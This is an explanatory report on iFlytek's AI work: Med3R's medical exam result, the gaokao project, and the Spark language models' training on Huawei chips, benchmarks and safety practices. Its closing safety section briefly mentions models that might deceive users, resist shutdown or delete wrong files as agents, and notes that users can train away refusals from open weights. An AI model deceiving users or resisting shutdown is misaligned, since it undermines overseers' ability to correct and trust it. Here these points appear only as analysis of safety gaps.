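Language models surpassed these results within three years. According to Kocijan and colleagues, one reached 63.7 per cent on the 273 sentences in 2018, and Kocijan's system reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019. That November, a version of RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions written by online workers. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without such fine-tuning. People score about 92 to 96 per cent on most tests of this sort.

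Several of the people who created the contest helped to write that history. They thought the test had been a poor measure of common sense, and did not conclude that machines had acquired it. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, although the rules barred such sentences. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation for the choice. The author and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in early 2011 that a prize would attract "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so the paper's low assessment of their common sense is out of date, but its criticism of the test still holds.

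### The medical licensing examination

In August 2017 a program called Med3R took the written part of China's National Medical Licensing Examination and scored 456 out of 600, well above the pass mark of 360. *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2018) reports that the program beat 96.3 per cent of the human candidates.

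Med3R's exam result is much stronger evidence than the pronoun contest. The health ministry admitted the program as a special candidate for that year's exam, and the national examination centre reported the score, so the result doesn't rely on the developers' own marking. People with no stake in the program set the pass mark.

The five authors worked at Tsinghua University's department of electronic engineering, iFlytek's medical business and a joint laboratory of Tsinghua and iFlytek Research in Beijing. None listed an address at the State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence.

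Med3R finds relevant text and then scores the possible answers against it. Wu and colleagues named its parts after human study habits, but the process is statistical:

1. "Free reading" learns word vectors from medical texts, as Liu's group did from Wikipedia. Med3R has seven kinds, based on relationships in the layout of textbooks. In one, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, is close to the diseases that a doctor might mistake for it. In another it is close to its symptoms.
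2. For each question, a search collects a "digest" of passages that seem relevant.
3. "Guided reading" trains the system on medical questions with known answers. It adjusts the vectors until the right answer scores higher than each wrong one, given the question and the digest. It also gives a term different vectors in different contexts, so that "nephritis" (inflamed kidneys) in a question about lupus differs from "nephritis" in one about an allergy.
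4. Three networks then judge the answers. One goes by the key words of the question, one by the most useful sentence in the digest, and one by all the passages together, for cases where no single sentence settles the matter. In the paper's example, the key words leave options A, D and E, a sentence from the digest rules out E, and the passages together favour A.

Before the examination, medical experts wrote seven practice papers, on which Med3R averaged 78 per cent. With only one of its three networks, it averaged 67 or 68 per cent, above the 60 per cent needed to pass. The vectors and the search were therefore probably enough for a pass, and combining the networks raised the score to a high pass. R-net, a reader that had led SQuAD earlier in 2017, averaged 52 per cent on the same papers.

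Med3R might have met some of the questions before. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the 2017 paper with their training questions, counting how many characters they would have to change to turn one into the other. Very few were close. That method catches copied questions but can miss the same case in different words. (Human candidates practise on old questions too, so some overlap would not make the comparison unfair.)

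They also tested the system on 5,000 patient records, 100 for each of 50 diseases, from places including a district of Hefei. Without further training it named the recorded disease 92 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts. After training on another 10,000 records it beat the average of four qualified clinicians.

This second result deserves more caution than the examination score. Somebody had already questioned each patient and written up the complaint and its history, which is a large part of diagnosis. The patients all had one of 50 diseases, in equal numbers, whereas a real clinic sees a few common illnesses and many rare ones. The correct answer was the disease code in the record, so if the extra records came from the same clinics, Med3R could also have learned how local doctors tend to write and code, an advantage that the four clinicians may not have had.

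A multiple-choice paper leaves out even more, because the candidate never has to examine anyone, decide what to ask next, notice that a patient is holding something back, or think of a diagnosis that isn't listed. China tests practical skills separately, and Med3R took only the written part.

General-purpose language models have since scored much higher. In *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination*, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged about 91 per cent on written questions from 2004 to 2022, though questions that old may have been in their training data. The study also did not cover the practical part, and it left clinical use to future research.

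### The university entrance project

iFlytek announced that a machine would take the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, which about nine million people a year sat at the time. China Daily's *Robot aims for gaokao by 2020* (2015) gave the goal as beating 80 per cent of students in 2020, enough for a place at a leading university. Liu Qingfeng thought that passing would be easy, because a machine has a better memory than a person, but that reaching the top fifth would be hard.

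The money came from the 863 Programme, a state high-technology scheme dating from 1986. iFlytek led the project, whose title translates roughly as "key technologies and systems for human-like intelligence based on big data". Science and Technology Daily reported in June 2016 that more than 30 universities, institutes and companies took part, including Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

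Reports of the goal differed. Li (2016), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in May, described a plan for the machine to take Chinese, mathematics and the combined humanities paper in 2017 and beat the cut-off for key universities. By 2020 it was to get into Peking or Tsinghua, which admit far fewer than one candidate in a hundred. Cheng (2018), writing for the news site iChongqing in August, also gave 2020 as the deadline, but for reaching the admission score for top-tier universities in general.

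Zhunxing Yunxue, a company in Chengdu, handled mathematics, the subject with the best-documented scores. Its developers wanted a system that reasons from stored knowledge instead of looking up old questions. One of them told Li that even a primary-school puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage requires the solver to know how many legs each animal has. In 2016 the company said the system had scored 115 out of 150 on recent Beijing papers.

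The system did less well in public trials. In March 2017 it scored 93 on a paper for which a class of 43 pupils in Chengdu averaged 106, according to Yicai Global. On 7 June, the day of the real mathematics examination, it worked offline and under supervision. It scored 105 on a Beijing paper in 22 minutes and 100 on a national paper in ten, according to the project's publicity on PR Newswire, *Chinese Robot Challenged CEE Math Papers and Scored 105 Points at Best*. Both papers were the easier version set for humanities students, and the system received the questions as electronic text, so it did not have to read a printed page. Under these conditions, 70 per cent was a respectable score for 2017, but well below the standard for admission to Tsinghua University.

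For **history**, *Which is the Effective Way for Gaokao* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2017), from the Institute of Automation with 863 funding, compared two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. It used 744 questions from exam papers set between 2011 and 2015. One asks what the Soviet Union meant to counter when it set up its economic council for socialist countries; the answer is the Marshall Plan. The first method, a search system, looked in Baidu's online encyclopaedia for links between the question and each answer, such as how often the names occur together. The second, a neural network, combined the question with 198 sentences from a history syllabus and judged which answer fitted.

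Search did better when the answers were names, but the network did far better when they were whole sentences. Together they got 46.9 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. (The text of the paper gives 42.6, but the scores for the two types of question average out at 46.9.) The score for a whole exam would probably be lower, since the researchers left out questions with graphs or tables, of which there were "quite a lot", and did not attempt written answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues at Nanjing University had already built a search system that used Wikipedia to answer history questions (*Taking up the Gaokao Challenge*, 2016).

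For **Chinese**, HFL's researchers built a system that marks essays rather than one that takes the exam. They trained it on a small number of essays that teachers had marked. According to Science and Technology Daily, an essay gets a better mark for neatness if the handwriting software reads it with high confidence. The system also compares the essay's key words with words related to the set title, to check whether the pupil has kept to the subject. Other measures cover vocabulary, grammar and structure, and a neural network is meant to capture the theme. Schools in Anhui and Hunan were already trying the system in other examinations. Marking essays is useful, but it is a different skill from writing them, and the key-word check might penalise a pupil who approached the title indirectly.

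No final score for the whole project is known, either for the planned attempt at three subjects in 2017 or for the 2020 deadline. The known results fall short of the target and come from separate systems that different partners built for different subjects. Nothing suggests that anyone combined them into one system.

By 2024 a single general-purpose model could do much of what the project was meant to achieve. In *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88 out of 100 in history, including 44 of the 48 marks for multiple choice. It scored only 59 in geography, where the best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored 70.

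## Spark language models, Chinese chips and safety work

Med3R answered medical questions, each gaokao system dealt with one school subject, and none could do another's job. BERT made such systems easier to build, but developers still needed a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. A large language model is trained on a huge amount of text and then learns to follow instructions, so the same model can translate a letter, write a program or explain a diagnosis.

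Spark is iFlytek's family of language models. The company lists seven core abilities for it: writing, understanding language, answering factual questions, logical reasoning, mathematics, programming, and handling images and sound as well as text. iFlytek still makes specialised models for speech, interpreting, teaching and medicine, but now derives them from Spark.

The laboratory's role in building Spark is unclear. The description of core research in iFlytek's 2025 annual report names the laboratory as one of two national centres that the company hosts, but does not say which unit built Spark. Other documents link Spark models to other parts of the company. A wholly owned subsidiary, 词元星火, released the small open versions, according to 快科技's *科大讯飞星火X2.5-4B、1.7B开源* (2026). A paper on a Spark model for mathematical proof lists iFlytek Research as the affiliation of all ten authors. It seems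 safest to credit Spark to iFlytek as a whole.

### From the first Spark to Spark-X2.6

- May 2023: iFlytek released the first Spark. That August a research centre of the Xinhua news agency put 500 questions to the main Chinese models and ranked Spark first, as Ma (2023) reported in *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models*.
- January 2024: Spark 3.5 was the first version that iFlytek said it had trained entirely on Chinese hardware.
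- January 2025: Spark X1 was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. After an upgrade in April, iFlytek said that it rivalled OpenAI's o1, according to Ma (2025), in *iFlytek claims its latest LLM rivals OpenAI and DeepSeek*.
- November 2025: Spark X1.5 had 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion were active at a time.
- By June 2026: Spark X2 was out. TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model* put it on a par with the world's top models.
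- 7 September 2026: Spark X2.5, the same size as X1.5, concentrated on programming and on agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) described only its two small companions as open.
- 22 October 2026: iFlytek released Spark-X2.6.

### Why iFlytek trains on Huawei chips

In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei announced Feixing-1 (飞星一号, "Flying Star One"), a platform for training large models on about 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The annual report's glossary describes Spark as trained on Chinese clusters since its release in May 2023. Feixing-1 was announced five months after that release, so the description probably fits later versions of Spark better than the first.

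iFlytek had little choice, since the Entity List made American chips hard to get. It has also made the restriction a selling point. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu Qingfeng offered iFlytek to foreign governments and developers as a "second option" and accepted that the United States still leads in computing infrastructure. Liu also said that the company's system can train on both Nvidia's platforms and Chinese ones, so iFlytek has evidently kept its software compatible with Nvidia's.

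iFlytek calls Spark the only mainstream general model in China trained wholly on domestic hardware. It defines a mainstream model as one whose app is among the ten most downloaded or which ranks in the top ten by share of contracts won, so smaller rivals are excluded however they train their models. iFlytek's lead may also be shrinking. According to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), a team in Shenzhen has used Huawei's Ascend 910C for the later stages of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest Chinese models.

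### What had to be rebuilt

Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and CUDA, the programming system that comes with them. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the software layers between AI programs and CANN. PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to write models, needs an adapter that translates each operation into one CANN can run. Another library passes data between chips. vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, has a separate Ascend version that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features. Developers have to redo part of this work whenever the original changes.

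Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they are trained partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempted solutions, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The chips therefore alternate between generating solutions and updating the model, which require different arrangements of the model's parameters. Some attempts are also far longer than others, so chips that finish early sit idle.

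Huawei's account of its reasoning model, *Pangu Embedded* (2025), describes what this takes on 1,024 Ascend chips. The engineers split the arithmetic within each layer across eight chips and spread the layers over eight such groups, so each copy of the model occupied 64 chips. They ran 16 copies in parallel. They also developed software to rearrange the parameters when the model switches between generating text and learning from it, a scheduler that tolerates delays, and a method of splitting long texts to fit the chips' memory.

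iFlytek has reported progress on similar problems, with much less detail. It says that X1 solved the efficiency of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. For X1.5, Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* gives a rise in "reasoning efficiency" from 25 to 84 per cent and links it to steadier problem-solving. The figures more likely measure how well the training used the chips, because the annual report presents X1.5's advance as one of training efficiency.

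*科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026), a 澎湃新闻 article that reads much like a company release, gives two more figures for X2.6. Chinese chips have limited memory and move data slowly, so iFlytek assigns computing power according to the length of each task. This made training on very long texts about four times as efficient. Running the finished model became 4.5 times as efficient, partly through a four-level store for intermediate results. The article gives no baseline for either figure. If iFlytek compared the new methods with its own old ones on the same chips, the system could still be slower than Nvidia's even if the gains are real.

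### How iFlytek teaches a model to reason

*Spark-Prover-X1* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of reasoning training at iFlytek. It describes a small relative of Spark, with seven billion parameters, that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. A program called a proof assistant then checks every step and accepts or rejects each proof. The last of the ten authors is Cong Liu, presumably the Liu Cong who headed iFlytek Research in 2023. Two other authors, Quan Liu and Si Wei, are probably the researchers of those names who worked on the 2016 pronoun contest.

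A proof in such a language is a series of moves called tactics. Each one changes the state, meaning what is known so far and what remains to be shown. To prove that the square of an even number is even, one might replace *n* with 2*k*. The goal is then to show that 4*k*² is even, which is easier. Published proofs usually list the moves and leave out the states, so a model sees what a mathematician did without seeing what it achieved. Much of the method is a way of putting the missing information back:

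1. Collect formal proofs, code and tutorials from the internet, along with ordinary mathematics problems.
2. Run the proofs through the proof assistant and record the state before and after every tactic. Give a language model the earlier state and the tactic, and ask it to reason in words about what the next state will be. Keep the reasoning only if the prediction matches the recorded state.
3. Translate ordinary problems into formal statements and have existing models try to prove them. This produced more than four million statements, of which the models could prove about half.
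4. For the unsolved ones, have a language model plan a proof and break it into smaller goals that together would be enough. Check the plan, and add it to the training material.
5. Train the base model on all of this. From it, train one model that translates problems and one that proves them, use both to produce better data, and repeat.
6. Finish with a round of reinforcement learning on the hardest problems.

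The last step uses a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. In its standard form, each attempt gets a score of (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *r* is its reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose two proofs out of eight pass and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so each successful proof scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems have to be hard but still solvable in some attempts.

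With 32 attempts at each problem, the prover solved 27 of the several hundred problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American university contest, and 24 per cent of those in CombiBench, a combinatorics set. Its average pass rate over all the tests was 37.0 per cent, which Zhou and colleagues reported as the best for an open model of about its size.

iFlytek's independence in hardware did not extend to the data for this project. In the first round, the proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 helped to check the translations. Borrowing from other models is common and saves a great deal of work. But "trained on Chinese hardware" describes where a model's own training ran, and leaves open which chips had trained the models it learned from.

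The fullest description of a Spark model is XHToken's model card *Spark-X2.5-4B*, which covers a four-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. The card confirms that iFlytek trained the model on Huawei Ascend clusters. The team started with about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and added a stage for very long texts. After fine-tuning on good examples, the team used reinforcement learning to produce several specialist models, in areas such as programming and tool use, and then trained a single model to combine their strengths.

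The small model also uses a form of attention that requires less computation. In ordinary attention, every token can draw on every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In Spark-X2.5-4B, three out of four layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and the fourth attends to all earlier tokens. With a short window and a very long text, the model stores little more than a quarter of what it would if every layer used ordinary attention.

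### Spark-X2.6 and mixture of experts

Spark-X2.6 has 293 billion parameters but uses only 30 billion for any one token. Models of this kind are called mixtures of experts. In many of their layers, a number of smaller networks, the experts, take the place of one large network. A router scores the experts for each token, picks a few, and adds up their outputs:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

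Here *x* is the vector for the token, each *E* is the output of a chosen expert, and each *g* is the weight the router gives that output. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Training divides the work among them in whatever way reduces errors, and the division often makes no obvious sense to a person.

Spark-X2.6 does about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that an ordinary model with 293 billion parameters would do. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 293 gigabytes, so the experts have to be spread across several chips and tokens have to move between them. This design suits Chinese hardware by reducing the arithmetic but strains it by making the chips exchange more data.

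Global Times reported that iFlytek had open-sourced the model and was running it on a Chinese cluster of 10,000 accelerators, but did not mention a licence. The small X2.5 models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. X2.6 can take in a million tokens at once, four times as many as the large X2.5 could, according to IT之家's *科大讯飞星火X2.5模型发布* (2026). Its parameter counts match those of X2.5 and X1.5, which suggests, but does not prove, that iFlytek has been training one basic design further instead of starting afresh.

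### How good the models are

iFlytek said that X2.6 had reached levels comparable to leading systems on several benchmarks. Two months earlier its president, Wu Xiaoru, had made investors a more modest promise, that the new model would be in China's first tier for programming ability and value for money (证券时报's *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型*). Liu Qingfeng added at the launch that Spark does better in real workplaces than its benchmark scores suggest. That may be true, since iFlytek knows its customers in schools and hospitals well, but outsiders cannot check it without data from those workplaces.

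The best outside evidence is for X2. In June 2026 a research institute of the *Yangcheng Evening News*, a Guangdong newspaper, gave eight models that year's gaokao. Spark X2 scored above 700 out of 750 in both the science and the humanities tracks, according to 中金在线's *8款大模型同场高考，讯飞星火物理类、历史类双线站上700分* (2026). The scores are limited evidence of Spark's rank in 2026, because other strong models may have scored just as well, and school examinations are the field iFlytek knows best.

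SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, covers a wider range of skills. Programming as an agent makes up a quarter of the score, and the rest covers mathematics, science, following instructions, planning and avoiding made-up facts. 快科技 reported SuperCLUE's July 2026 results for 12 Chinese models, led by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with 71.48 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 70.68. Spark was not among the seven models named in the report.

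No score for X2.6 was found on the widely used index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July. In August, Willison (2026) reported on a weblog about AI that GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion, both scored 53. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with only 27 billion. Spark is much smaller than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Qwen's result shows that total size is a poor guide to a model's score.

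For the small Spark there are detailed scores, all from its makers:

| Test | Spark-X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 44.4 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 41.6 | 38.8 | 53.1 |
| Gaokao mathematics 2026 (out of 150) | 133.4 | 130.3 | 135.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 |

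Spark scores slightly higher than the Qwen model of the same size in school mathematics and almost the same in science. Its big leads are in tasks that use tools, but some of these look odd. The larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one on BrowseComp, so the set-up may not have suited Qwen. SWE-bench Pro is meant to be the harder of the two software tests. Both Qwen models scored lower on it than on the other test, but Spark-X2.5-4B scored higher. Its training may have included tasks that resemble those in SWE-bench Pro, or the team may have run the two tests differently. Anybody can download the model, so an independent rerun would be easy.

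### Content rules and safety

In China, "AI safety" refers to two quite different kinds of work, one of which is content control. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public are responsible for its output, which must reflect "core socialist values" and must not, for instance, call for the overthrow of the state. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment.

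iFlytek found out that October how costly a lapse can be. Text critical of Mao Zedong turned up on one of its learning devices for children, and its shares fell by 10 per cent, the most the exchange allowed in a day. No one was in physical danger, and the device had not slipped out of anyone's control. The trouble was political, and a company that sells to schools and government offices has every reason to guard against it.

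The other kind of safety work involves studying whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might deceive its users or resist being shut down. A content filter does little about most of these risks, because an agent can do harm, such as deleting the wrong files, without writing anything forbidden.

Spark's public documents contain very little about such dangers. The card for Spark-X2.5-4B reports 21 tests, but none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, its knowledge of weapons, or whether it misbehaves when given tools. This gap matters because iFlytek promotes the model for agents. Once the weights are public, users can also train away any refusals, and iFlytek cannot recall the copies. A model with four billion parameters probably poses little danger. The much larger X2.6 needs such tests more, but the launch reports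 in Global Times and 澎湃新闻 include none.

At the launch, safety mostly meant protecting data. In one demonstration, a small model on the user's computer chose to send a contract to the large remote model for review. It first removed the sensitive details and asked the user's permission, then put the details back afterwards. iFlytek says that its system chooses correctly between local and remote processing 96.1 per cent of the time. That figure does not distinguish errors that are merely wasteful from any that send private documents to the wrong place. The company's "digital employees" for offices also leave key decisions to a person and keep records for inspection. These are sensible protections against ordinary mistakes, and the human check would also help against a misbehaving agent if the person has time to look.

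In December 2024 a group of Chinese AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments do not appear in the card or the two launch reports, so it is unclear whether iFlytek took part. A search also found no published risk framework for Spark, no outside safety assessment, and no paper on hallucination or alignment under the laboratory's name. This is weak evidence about iFlytek's internal practices, because companies can give test results to regulators without publishing them, and the laboratory's members at USTC may publish such papers under the university's name.
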